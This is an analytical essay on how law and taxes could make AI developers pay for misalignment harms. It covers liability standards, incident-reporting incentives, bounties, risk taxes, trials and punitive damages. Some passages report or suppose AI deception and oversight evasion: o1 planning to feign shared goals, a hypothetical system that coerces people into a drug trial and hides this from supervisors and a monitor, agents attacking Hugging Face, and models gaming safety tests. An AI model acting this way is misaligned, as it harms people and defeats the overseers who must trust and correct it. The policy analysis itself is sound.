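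Boeglin offers this mainly as a way to train AI systems and leaves a full account of tort liability to later work. But if courts used it as a test, they would examine instructions, warnings and permissions, which they could often check in logs, instead of the inside of a model. He discusses a 2024 experiment in which researchers told OpenAI's o1 model to maximise economic growth at all cost. The model planned to pretend that it shared the aims of a fictional city planner who cared most about sustainability. Boeglin identifies a breach of good faith, because the model misrepresented its objectives, and a breach of loyalty, because it had an undisclosed conflict of interest. A court could find both breaches without deciding whether o1 really wanted anything.

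He also suggests that liability should depend on a system's "alignment profile". The user may be the right person to pay if the system is fully under human control, serves only its user, interprets the user correctly and leaves ethical choices beyond the law to the user. The developer may be the right one if it has not brought the system fully under control, or if the system partly serves the developer's interests, often misunderstands users or imposes many ethical judgements of its own. The aim is to charge whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply.

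That last condition could discourage developers from adding ethical safeguards beyond what the law requires, because doing so would make them more responsible for the system's behaviour. A developer that builds a more obedient system could shift liability to users. Courts could avoid this by counting reasonable safeguards in the developer's favour.

An unlawful act alone would not prove misalignment either. The United States has hundreds of thousands of laws and regulatory provisions, and Boeglin accepts that a well-aligned system might sometimes run a legal risk. Current law does not recognise AI systems as legal agents, so courts or legislators would have to adopt his standards by analogy. The standards apply only to conduct, so the victim would also have to show that the conduct caused the loss.

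### Why a fine can reduce reporting

All of these methods need records, and a fine gives the developer a reason not to create or share them. Let *F* be the fine for an incident, *q* the chance that somebody else exposes it, and *D* an extra penalty for hiding it. A company that considers only the money reports the incident if *F* is less than *q*(*F* + *D*). With a fine of $100 million and a 20% chance of exposure, the extra penalty has to exceed $400 million to make reporting less expensive than hiding. Without an extra penalty, the regulator could get the same result by cutting the fine to below $20 million for companies that report.

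A company can also avoid finding faults by not looking for them. How strong this incentive is depends on what triggers payment. A developer that must pay for any harm gains from finding a fault early, because it can fix the fault and avoid damages, but it has less to gain if it must pay for failing a test, because every extra test could mean another payment. Negligence law creates a milder version of the problem, because claimants can later use an internal warning to prove that the company knew of a danger. After data breaches, American companies often have outside lawyers direct the investigation to make the results harder for claimants to obtain, and some lawyers advise against a written report.

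Some governments respond by requiring developers to report incidents. Under California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to warn an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and a type of near miss in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The near miss counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone would probably count only under the near-miss provision, and the developer would be the first to judge whether it did. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would hardly change the company's calculation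 in the example above.

Aviation regulators have long encouraged reporting by reducing punishment. In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had narrowly escaped a crash after making the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots. The United States set up a confidential reporting system in 1976 and had NASA run it, so that pilots did not have to send reports to the agency that could suspend their licences. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Denmark adopted confidential, penalty-free reporting in 2001, and reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. The increase shows that controllers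 had been staying silent, but not how many accidents the reports prevented.

AI developers would be harder to protect in this way. Removing names can hide one pilot among thousands, but most people in the industry could tell which of the few frontier developers had filed a report. Unlike a pilot, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars may also worry more about lawsuits and its share price than about the fine.

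Other regulators reward companies that report themselves with a smaller penalty instead of anonymity. The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a penalty if a company finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days and fixes it, though the company may still have to give up what it saved by breaking the rule. American antitrust authorities go further and offer immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses. After they made this offer more generous and predictable in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. An AI regulator could waive most of the fine for prompt disclosure while leaving victims free to claim compensation.

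Disclosure discounts work better if the company expects an employee to speak up. California protects employees who report catastrophic risks from retaliation, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across the evidence by accident might have to rely on weaker general laws. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) both protects and pays whistleblowers, and has paid about $2 billion in awards. According to *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program*, the SEC received more than 3,000 tips in 2012, and the number more than doubled by 2020 and again by 2023. Money attracts tips, but many lead nowhere, and the same article warns that AI will increase the potential for abuse.

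### Fine-insured bounties

In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes extending payment for evidence to almost the whole criminal justice system. Offenders would pay cash fines, and private bounty hunters would collect a reward only if they secured a conviction. Everyone would have to carry enough insurance to cover their fines, so insurers would have a reason to monitor risky clients. *Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent* applies the idea to AI and calls it a "hare-brained scheme". In its example, Arkansas imposes a $1,000 fine on anyone who tries to advance AI and gives the money to whoever turned them in. Each additional colleague could then report them, and someone with a history of buying AI chips might pay a higher insurance premium.

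Hanson's *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* sets the fine high enough to make up for offenders who escape and to cover the cost of enforcement. A violation that does $10 million of harm and has a 25% chance of detection would carry a fine of $40 million plus enforcement costs. The bounty should usually be smaller than the fine, because competing hunters would tend to spend about as much on pursuit as they expected to earn, and a very large bounty could make enforcement cost more than the violation.

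The gap between the fine and the bounty creates an opportunity for bribery. *The Catches*, from Extinction Bounties, a website that advocates the scheme, gives the example of a lab facing a $50 million fine and a hunter who would receive $10 million of it. If the lab pays the hunter $15 million for silence, it saves $35 million and the hunter gets $5 million more than the bounty. Hanson notes that such deals are risky for the lab, because another hunter may have the same evidence and the first can demand more money later. He would still ban most contact between hunters and insurers when the gap is large. That would make it harder for a hunter to warn an insurer before a violation happened. A hunter might also prefer to wait for the violation and collect the bounty, which could be disastrous if the violation is a dangerous training run.

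Extinction Bounties predicts that bounty hunters would push detection rates close to 100%. This is plausible for a large secret project, but not for a small one. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance that someone reports is 87% in a project with 200 people and 5% in a project with five. Real employees do not decide independently, and a company can limit what each of them knows. Even a successful informer may prove only that the project exists. Bounties therefore work much better for clear violations, such as an unlicensed training run or an unreported incident, than for disputes about whether misalignment caused a loss.

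Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* would leave the definition of a violation "a little fuzzy", which would make false accusations more attractive and insurance harder to price. Paying bounties only for convictions discourages baseless claims, but not all weak ones. A bounty hunter with a 5% chance of winning $10 million has an expected gain of $500,000, so a case that costs $200,000 is worth bringing unless the loser faces a penalty. Hanson suggests that competition between hunters might allow lower standards of proof, which would make such cases even more attractive. AI violations are also unusually easy to create, because a hunter could manipulate a model into misbehaving and then report its developer.

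Engineers who find a fault need to discuss it with colleagues, but a large bounty would give them a reason to collect evidence quietly instead. The scheme's supporters see mutual suspicion as an advantage, and Extinction Bounties describes labs where nobody can trust a co-worker, an intern or a boss. Creating suspicion makes sense against a price-fixing cartel, whose whole purpose is illegal, but most work at an AI company is lawful and some of it makes systems safer. The website acknowledges that badly defined violations could deter safety research.

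A narrower bounty would avoid much of this by rewarding employees who prove that their company hid an incident it had a duty to report. They would have to show what the company knew and when, which is easier to establish than misalignment. The penalties would have to be much larger than California's. The SEC pays whistleblowers up to 30% of what it collects. At that rate, a $1 million penalty would yield a bounty of $300,000, which is less than many engineers at frontier developers earn in a year.

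## Could the risk be taxed before any harm occurs?

A Pigouvian tax, charged on expected harm when a developer releases a system, would avoid most disputes over evidence that follow an incident. Nobody would have to prove that misalignment caused a loss, and hiding an incident would not reduce the tax. But the tax authority would have to estimate the risk in advance.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) built an economic model of this problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They conclude that a regulator should control testing and release directly, because no simple tax gets both right. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its main result has changed since earlier drafts.

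### The tax that would work

In the model, a single developer has already built an AI system and decides how many of *N* households may use it. It decides once in the short run and again later, when early use may have revealed something about the risks. Each user will pay up to *v*, which is the system's value to them minus any harm they expect it to do them. The external cost is the harm to everyone else, such as fraud or political polarisation. Each additional user does *h* of harm to every household, so *m* users do *h* × *m* of harm to each. The developer either escapes this harm (χ = 0) or suffers as much as one household (χ = 1).

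Without regulation, the developer releases the system if *v* is at least χ*E*ᵈ(*h*), where *E*ᵈ is the developer's expectation. The release benefits society only if *v* is at least (*N* + χ)*E*ˢ(*h*), where *E*ˢ is society's expectation. Suppose there are 100 million households and each user would pay $100. The release becomes harmful once each user costs every household more than about a ten-thousandth of a cent, but a developer with χ = 1 would release the system unless that cost exceeded $100.

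The tax that closes this gap is

*T* = *N* × *h* × *m*

The developer pays an amount equal to the harm one user does to one household, multiplied by the number of households and the number of users. Charging this after the harm appears is an ideal form of strict liability. If the developer also agrees with society about the odds of harm, its interest matches society's, and it tests and releases exactly as much as it should.

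The tax fails if the developer is more optimistic than society. The developer then expects to pay only *N* × *E*ᵈ(*h*) × *m*, and it values the release at (*N* + χ)[*E*ˢ(*h*) − *E*ᵈ(*h*)]*m* more than society does. A developer that expects no harm will always release. Limited liability causes a similar failure even when the developer and society agree on how likely harm is. Guerreiro and colleagues represent it by capping the tax at the developer's revenue in the same period, so the developer ignores any harm above that amount.

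A tax on expected harm, charged in advance, relies on the regulator's estimate of that harm instead of the developer's. In principle the regulator must also add χ[*E*ˢ(*h*) − *E*ᵈ(*h*)]*m*, because an optimistic developer underestimates the harm it will suffer itself. The developer could reduce this addition by pretending to be more worried than it is. But with 100 million households, the addition is at most a hundred-millionth of the main tax. A tax in advance therefore works well for the final decision to release, even if the regulator knows nothing about what the developer believes.

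The initial trial is harder to tax correctly. An optimistic developer expects the trial to bring good news, so it values the trial more than the regulator does and includes too many people. A tax could correct this only if it varied with the developer's private beliefs. A single rate per user would leave the most optimistic developers' trials too large and push more cautious developers towards trials that are too small. Limited liability makes the problem worse, because once the tax has taken all the revenue from a trial, adding more users costs the developer little or nothing.

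### The $5 billion charge

In the example of a release that would earn $2 billion but has a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm, a $5 billion charge stops the release whatever the developer believes about the risk. Under liability, a developer that thinks the chance is only 0.01% would go ahead, because it would expect to pay only $500 million even if it could cover the full harm. Since the developer is worth only $800 billion, it would expect to lose at most $80 million.

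The tax authority has to know that the chance of harm is 0.1%, or at least that it is above the break-even point of 0.04%. A rough estimate might be enough for this release. But if the true chance were 0.01% and the authority charged $5 billion anyway, it would block a release worth $1.5 billion to the world.

A flat charge also gives the developer no reason to make the system safer. Suppose the developer could spend $300 million on precautions that cut the chance of disaster by 80%, to 0.02%. Expected harm would fall to $1 billion, and the release would leave the world $700 million better off instead of $3 billion worse off. The next table shows what the developer expects to gain under different charges.

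| Charge | Gain without precautions | Gain with precautions | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat tax of $5 billion | −$3 billion | −$3.3 billion | Does not release |
| Flat tax of $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.7 billion | Releases without precautions |
| Tax equal to the measured risk | −$3 billion | $0.7 billion | Takes precautions and releases |
| Strict liability, developer believes 0.1% | $1.2 billion | $1.54 billion | Takes precautions and releases |
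| Strict liability, developer believes 0.01% | $1.92 billion | $1.68 billion | Releases without precautions |

In this example, only the tax on measured risk would both stop the dangerous version and permit the safer one. Under liability, a developer with accurate beliefs would take precautions, even though it could pay for less than a sixth of the damage. An overoptimistic developer with the same assets would not. A liability rule that would otherwise work tolerably well can therefore fail if the developer misjudges the odds.

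### A trial before the decision

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy. If the regulator thinks the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, it permits a full release immediately. Otherwise it restricts the system to a trial with a limited number of users. After the trial, it either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

The limit works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and ignores most of the harm to others, so each wants to run a larger trial than the regulator does, and the limit brings all the trials to the same size. A tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the approved number of users could have the same effect, but it would in effect be a limit enforced with money.

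The best trial size depends on how quickly the trial produces information. The probability that a trial with *m* users reveals something useful is (*m*/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees a result and α is between zero and one. If α is one half, a trial with κ/100 users has a 10% chance of success. The regulator chooses the size by comparing the value of the information for the later decision with the harm the trial might cause. With α at one half, a developer that sees twice the ratio of value to cost would choose a trial four times as large, up to κ users.

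In the running example, suppose there is a 90% chance that the system is fairly safe, with a 0.01% risk of disaster, and a 10% chance that it is much more dangerous, with a 0.91% risk. The average risk is still 0.1%, so a $5 billion tax would block the release. A trial that reliably distinguished the two cases would let the regulator approve the system if it turned out to be the safer kind, which would be worth $1.5 billion. Since there is a 90% chance of that result, the trial is worth $1.35 billion in advance, minus any harm it does. If a tax authority recalculated its charge after the same trial, the release decision would be the same. The advantage of direct control is that the regulator can ensure the right trial is run.

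Guerreiro and colleagues point to existing versions of this policy. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new products with a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have since done something similar. AI companies sometimes limit a release voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model through Project Glasswing, partly to learn about the model's risks.

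The model is less convincing for catastrophes than for harms like misinformation. It assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, which would limit the damage a small trial could do. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had no customers, and one dangerous system could escape from a trial of any size. The trial might also miss the danger. If even a full release has less than a 1% chance of disaster, a small trial will almost never produce one, and the regulator will have to judge the risk from warning signs such as attempts to get around controls.

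Some releases also can't be undone. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall every copy. When Guerreiro and colleagues consider an irreversible release, the policy no longer includes trials. The regulator permits systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbids the rest. In practice, a developer could still test a model privately before publishing its weights, which would recover some of the value of waiting.

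More fundamentally, the model calculates social welfare using the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's optimism is right, the regulator's limit will delay or block a useful system, even though the policy is optimal in the model. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charging for harm after it occurs works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides broadly agree about risk, and courts can enforce payment. The last two conditions seem to fail for catastrophic AI risk. The first is harder to judge, because a developer can know its own system better than anyone and still have little idea how likely a disaster is.

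### How the result changed

The claim that testing and approval achieve the best possible outcome is fairly recent. In the September 2024 revision of an earlier draft (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), the developer also chose how far to advance beyond existing technology, and a larger advance was more useful but more uncertain. Testing and approval could deal with a finished system, but the developer might still build one that was riskier than society wanted.

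A regulator could prevent this by threatening to reject every system that advanced by the wrong amount, but only if developers believed the threat. They would have no reason to, because once a developer had spent the money and built a system that was useful anyway, the regulator would be better off approving it. Economists call a policy like this time-inconsistent.

Caution about release can also lead to more ambitious innovation. In a numerical example from the 2024 revision, an unregulated developer chooses an innovation level of 0.6. A planner forced to release the system to everyone immediately would choose only 0.16, but one that could test it first would choose 10.7, because it could withdraw a bad system. The example assumes that the test fully reveals the external harm, so the size of the difference has little practical meaning.

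The March 2025 version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), removed the innovation decision, treated the developer's beliefs as private, and made the chance of learning from a trial depend on the trial's size. With these changes, the two-stage policy achieves the social optimum. The result improved from second-best to optimal partly because the model dropped a decision that the policy could not control. This is a serious omission for frontier developers, because training decisions largely determine which systems a regulator will later have to consider.

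The 2024 and 2025 versions assumed that the developer suffers as much from the external harm as any household. The 2026 version keeps the 2025 result but allows for a developer that suffers none of that harm. It also corrects the 2024 version's claim that a tax in advance restores the social optimum even with limited liability, finding that this holds for the final release but not for the trial.

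### What reducing the risk is worth

The model does not estimate how large the harm from AI might be. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from US government agencies' value for preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of around 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP).

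How much society should spend also depends on whether the spending works. Jones's rule is

*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

Here *s* is the share of income society spends on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk that remains. The effectiveness term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. With η at 0.01, δ at 1% and *V* at 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend slightly less than 1.8% of its income.

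Jones's full model gives a much larger number. In its main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation ignores future generations. Valuing a future population as large as today's raises the share to 29.5%.

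The result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can currently check. Jones ran 10 million simulations that varied the risk between 0% and 2%, along with the other uncertain quantities. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. It is also zero if the risk is 0.1% and the other assumptions stay at their main values. Jones chose the ranges for the effectiveness of spending instead of estimating them from past safety research. The average therefore mostly supports the claim that society should probably spend at least 1% of GDP a year if the risk is around 1% and money can reduce it appreciably.

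Jones calculates how much society should spend on safety, assuming that someone will develop AI anyway, so the figures of 1%, 8% and 15.8% are not recommended tax rates for AI companies. A Pigouvian tax depends on how much harm a particular decision adds, and it can change that decision even if the government never spends the revenue on safety. Jones asks whether governments should tax graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, to fund safety research, but leaves the question open.

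The dollar value placed on a life helps determine how large the tax should be. At $10 million a life, a release that gave every American an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying would impose an expected cost of $100 on each person, or about $34 billion on the whole country. If the release instead added a full percentage point of risk, the expected cost would be about $34 trillion, which no developer could pay, so a correctly set tax would work as a ban.

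### What the authority could tax

Since nobody can observe risk directly, a government might tax something easier to count.

Computing power is perhaps the most practical substitute, because large training runs need huge numbers of chips and data centres keep records of their use. But a careful developer and a reckless one could use the same amount. If the computing used to train the system in the running example cost $1 billion, a 10% tax would raise $100 million and hardly affect the decision to release. Collecting $5 billion would require a rate of 500%, which would also stop harmless projects of the same size. The tax would also make safety tests more expensive unless the authority exempted them, and an exemption would give developers a reason to describe ordinary training as testing.

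A tax on training data would be less closely tied to danger. More data generally makes a model more capable, but a small collection of virology papers could make it more dangerous than millions of novels would. Developers can also reuse data or have one model generate data for another, so the authority would need rules for what counts as a new unit of data. A data tax makes more sense as a charge for using other people's work or personal information, because the harm from that use is more closely related to the data.

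Revenue is much easier to audit. A revenue tax also resembles the per-user charge in the Guerreiro model and would suit harms that grow with the number of customers. But it would miss experimental systems that earn nothing, including those in the July attack, and it would tax a popular, safe product more than a dangerous one with few buyers. Companies might pass much of the cost on to their customers. If the government taxed sales to its residents, developers could not avoid the tax just by moving their offices abroad, though they could still train models elsewhere.

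Taxes can also serve other purposes, such as compensating people who lose work to AI or paying for a regulator's staff and computers. A modest revenue tax could fund the testing that a better risk tax would require, but it should not be expected to prevent a catastrophe.

Measured risk is the right tax base in theory, and the only one of these that directly rewards precautions. In practice, an authority would probably have to sort systems into broad categories based on tests and safeguards. A developer near a boundary would have a strong reason to improve its score, and might train the system for the test without making it safer. Taxing a rough estimate of risk could still be better than taxing something that can be measured precisely but is only loosely related to risk.

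### Credits as well as penalties

Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, proposes using the tax system to reward safety as well as penalize companies whose systems are dangerous. Companies would receive a tax credit for safety research, including testing and alignment work, and larger deductions for it than for research that only makes systems more capable. Customers would receive an "AI Reliability Credit" for buying certified products, much like the tax incentives for energy-efficient appliances. Companies whose systems threatened public safety would pay surcharges and might have to return earlier tax benefits. The government would redistribute the revenue from these penalties.

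A credit would help pay for precautions that developers currently consider too expensive. In the running example, the overoptimistic developer thinks the $300 million of precautions would save it only $64 million in expected liability, so a credit would have to cover about 79% of the cost to make them worthwhile. The American research credit is generally no more than 20% of spending above a base amount. A safety credit of that size would not change the developer's decision, although it could encourage cheaper precautions.

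Credits also don't make the developer pay for the risk that remains. If the developer took the precautions but the system was still too dangerous, releasing it would be just as profitable as before. Penalties would have to deter the release, and taking back an earlier credit would add little to them, because returning $60 million would not worry a company that expected to earn $2 billion.

Arbel suggests that the US Internal Revenue Service could build on its experience of assessing tax claims for research. It would require detailed safety documentation and use industry benchmarks to detect "safety-washing", where a company presents ordinary work as safety work. Even an honest company may find the two hard to tell apart. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it safer, but it also makes a better product, so the government could end up paying for work the developer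 would have done anyway. The credit would be better spent on independent testing or research on failures that customers rarely notice.

### Charging the first developer more

Even an authority that could measure each system's danger might set the wrong tax, because the harm a release adds can depend on what other companies have already released. Suppose the first model that can help design a dangerous virus creates $5 billion of expected harm. A second, similar model adds only $1 billion, because most people who want to misuse this capability already have access to it. If the authority charges each developer the average of $3 billion, it collects the right total but undercharges the first developer by $2 billion and overcharges the second by the same amount.

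This can lead both developers to make the wrong decision. Suppose the first would earn $4 billion and the second $2 billion. The first releases its model even though the expected harm exceeds its earnings. The second stays out even though its release would do more good than harm once the first model is available. Separate taxes of $5 billion and $1 billion would stop the first release. The second release would then not be justified either, because the second developer would become the first and owe $5 billion.

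A higher tax on the first developer would also reduce the reward for winning a race, and so weaken one reason companies may cut safety testing. But each company might then wait for another to develop the capability first and pay the higher tax. The delay would be useful if researchers spent it making the capability safer, but if the capability was mainly beneficial, waiting would postpone those benefits. The authority would have to decide who was first, which is difficult when capabilities improve gradually and companies keep their best models secret.

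The objection is strongest for misuse, where one available system may be enough for an attacker. It is weaker for misalignment, because each new system could independently escape its developer's control. If two systems each have a separate 0.1% chance of causing the same disaster, the second raises the total from 0.1% to just under 0.2%, so taxing them equally is almost exactly right. The second system adds less risk if both would fail in the same circumstances, and more if its developer took less care in order to catch up. An authority would therefore need to know how each system might fail, as well as how capable it was and when it appeared.

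## Can punitive damages charge for catastrophes that no company could pay for?

A tax on risk requires an authority to estimate a system's danger before anything has gone wrong. A court could instead make the estimate after the system has caused a smaller harm. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed using punitive damages to charge developers this way for uninsurable risk, his term for the risk of harm too large for anyone to collect damages. He was still advocating the plan in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). A footnote in Ramakrishnan (2026), *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, lists the article as due to appear in the Oregon Law Review in 2027 under the title *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*.

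Under the first part of the plan, courts would treat training and deploying frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity and apply strict liability. The second part uses punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. If a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more, the developer would compensate the victims and also pay for the larger risk it took. Weil told AXRP that criminal law does something similar when it gives an attacker who was trying to kill a longer sentence than one who wasn't, even if the victim survives.

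Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives figures for his drug-company example. The AI system deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial, and hides this from its human supervisors and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $2 billion. That amount is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

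### The near-miss calculation

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's decision to train or deploy the system. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm expected from that decision. *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk, and *E*ₐ is its average across all compensable harms. *E*ₚ is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. Suppose one system deceives people (with an *E*ₚ of 1) and also makes billing errors (0.2). Each dollar of harm from deception would carry five times as much in punitive damages as a dollar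 of harm from billing errors, so the developer would have more reason to fix the deception.

In the running example, the release has an expected harm of $5 billion (a 0.1% chance of $5 trillion), but under ordinary strict liability a developer worth $800 billion bears only $0.8 billion of it. Punitive damages must cover the other $4.2 billion. If a near miss has a 2% chance, *C*ₜ is 2% of the harm a near miss does, so dividing by it multiplies the $4.2 billion by 50. The victims of a near miss must then receive $210 billion between them, which the developer can pay. If the chance is only 0.2%, they must receive $2.1 trillion, which is more than the developer is worth.

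| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | Award the developer can pay | Total expected liability | Expected gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $42 billion | $42 billion | $5 billion | −$3 billion |
| 2% | $210 billion | $210 billion | $5 billion | −$3 billion |
| 0.2% | $2.1 trillion | $800 billion | $2.4 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| 0.1% | $4.2 trillion | $800 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.4 billion |

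The developer bears the full expected harm only if the chance of a near miss is at least 0.525%. Below that, the method charges too little, though it may still deter the release. This release earns so little compared with its danger that it is unprofitable unless the chance of a near miss is below 0.15%.

More generally, if *q* is the chance of a near miss, *p* the chance of a catastrophe, *H* the harm from the catastrophe and *W* the most the developer can pay, the method can charge the developer in full only if 1 + *q*/*p* is at least *H*/*W*. In the example *H*/*W* is 6.25, so near misses must be at least 5.25 times as likely as catastrophes. Weil similarly argues that a thousand warning shots per catastrophe would let punitive damages cover harms a thousand times the insurable maximum, but that ten would probably not be enough for the most extreme risks. Extinction is much harder to cover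 than the $5 trillion disaster, because valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each puts the harm at $80,000 trillion, or 100,000 times what the developer is worth. Even if a release carried only a one in a million chance of extinction, the chance of a near miss would have to be about 10% for the developer to be charged in full.

This assumes that a release leads to at most one near miss or one catastrophe, and that every near miss ends in a judgment. It also assumes that the court and the developer both know the probabilities, that the developer cares only about expected money, and that compensation for the near miss is small enough to ignore. The developer must still be worth $800 billion when it has to pay. If it could lose only $400 billion, as Baker argued, the minimum chance of a near miss would rise from 0.525% to 1.15%. The calculation also subtracts the $0.8 billion the developer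 expects to lose in a real catastrophe, while Weil's formula would charge the whole $5 billion, or $250 billion per near miss.

The way Weil applies the formula makes the damages too small. He says *C*ₜ should be easy to estimate because the developer will withdraw a system once it proves misaligned, so a court need only add up the harm it has actually done. But then the victims' shares add up to one, and together they receive $4.2 billion instead of $210 billion. With a 2% chance of having to pay, the developer would expect to lose only $84 million. The drug trial has the same problem. Damages of $2 billion cover $2 billion of expected harm only if something like the trial was certain to go wrong. If the chance was 10%, the award should have been $20 billion. Courts can avoid this by using the harm expected in advance, as Weil's own definition requires, but then the jury has to estimate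 another probability.

If the probabilities were right, the method would reward precautions as effectively as a tax on measured risk does. The $300 million of precautions in the earlier example would cut the chance of disaster to 0.02%. If the chance of a near miss stayed at 2%, the award would fall from $210 billion to $42 billion, and the safer release would be worth $700 million to the developer.

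### Could a jury estimate the risk?

Weil proposes that experts start with specific routes to catastrophe, such as a system helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. For each route, one set of tests would estimate the probability that the system is capable of it, and another would estimate the probability that the system would take that route if it could. Multiplying the two probabilities by the harm gives the expected harm from that route. If the individual estimates are sound, their sum is a lower bound for *N*, because the experts will have missed some routes. But the estimates may be wrong, because a model that recognises tests may look less inclined to cause harm than it is.

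The jury would have to judge the decision as it looked at the time, so evaluators could use the incident to choose which routes to examine, but not to raise the probabilities they assign to those routes. *N* is what a reasonable person would have estimated with the information that the developer had or should have had. Including information the developer should have had limits the benefit of not looking. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A developer that skipped the tests would still leave less evidence of what they would have found.

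Suppose the victims' expert thinks there was a 20% chance that the system could cause the $5 trillion disaster and a 5% chance that it would do so if it could. The developer's expert says 5% and 0.2%. None of these figures is absurd, but the victims' figures give a 1% risk of disaster and the developer's give 0.01%. With a 2% chance of a near miss, the award would be $2.1 trillion on the victims' estimate and $21 billion on the developer's. A jury that averaged the two risks would award just over $1 trillion. If it chose 0.1% instead, which is ten times the lower estimate and a tenth of the higher one, it would award $210 billion.

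Weil accepts that juries would make large errors. He thinks this matters little so long as they aren't biased in one direction, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay on average. His argument is weaker for very large awards, which a developer may be unable to pay in full. If nine juries in ten awarded nothing and the tenth awarded $2.1 trillion, the average award would be the correct $210 billion. But the developer can't pay more than $800 billion, so it would expect to pay only $80 billion on average.

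Juries may also be biased. In a 1995 experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, three quarters of the people who judged a flood risk in advance thought it too small to justify more precautions. Most of those who were told that the flood had happened called the failure to take precautions negligent, and an attempt to correct for hindsight made no significant difference. In Weil's scheme, hindsight could make the award too high if the jury overestimates the risk of catastrophe, or too low if it thinks the near miss was bound to happen. Sunstein, Schkade and Kahneman found a more basic problem in 2000, when they gave people injury cases that differed only in how likely the wrongdoer was to escape detection. People didn't adjust punitive damages for that likelihood, although this is the kind of adjustment that turns $4.2 billion into $210 billion.

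Hanson's earlier proposal, *Foom Liability*, would limit juries' discretion with a checklist and a fixed formula. Weil told AXRP that the formula seemed fairly arbitrary, that many items on the list were matters of degree, and that juries would still need a lot of discretion. He would welcome a statute with a better formula and easier inputs, but didn't think anyone could write one yet. A legislature could also have specialists estimate the risk when a system is released and leave the jury to decide only whether a near miss occurred. This would remove much of the hindsight from the estimate, but the specialists would face the same problem as a tax authority.

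Weil's main defence is that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. But a jury needs a specific estimate of the risk to set damages, whereas a regulator deciding whether to allow the release in the example needs to know only whether the risk is above or below 0.04%.

### What the law would have to change

Strict liability is the smaller change. Many American courts call an activity abnormally dangerous if it isn't in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so the dispute would be mostly about whether training one is dangerous enough. Weil thinks it is, but that judges probably won't agree unless they understand AI risk better. A developer could reply that people use its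 models millions of times a day without injury.

Courts would also have to interpret foreseeability broadly. A developer can foresee that a misaligned system might hurt someone, but probably not that it would coerce people into a drug trial. Existing law usually requires only that the general type of harm was foreseeable, and judges can describe that type broadly or narrowly.

In almost every state, damages for a death exclude the value of the victim's life to the victim. If everyone died quickly and painlessly, no relatives would survive to claim damages either, so a court that applied the law literally would value human extinction at zero. Weil doesn't expect a court that had accepted the rest of his argument to do this, but he would prefer statutes to include the value of the life itself.

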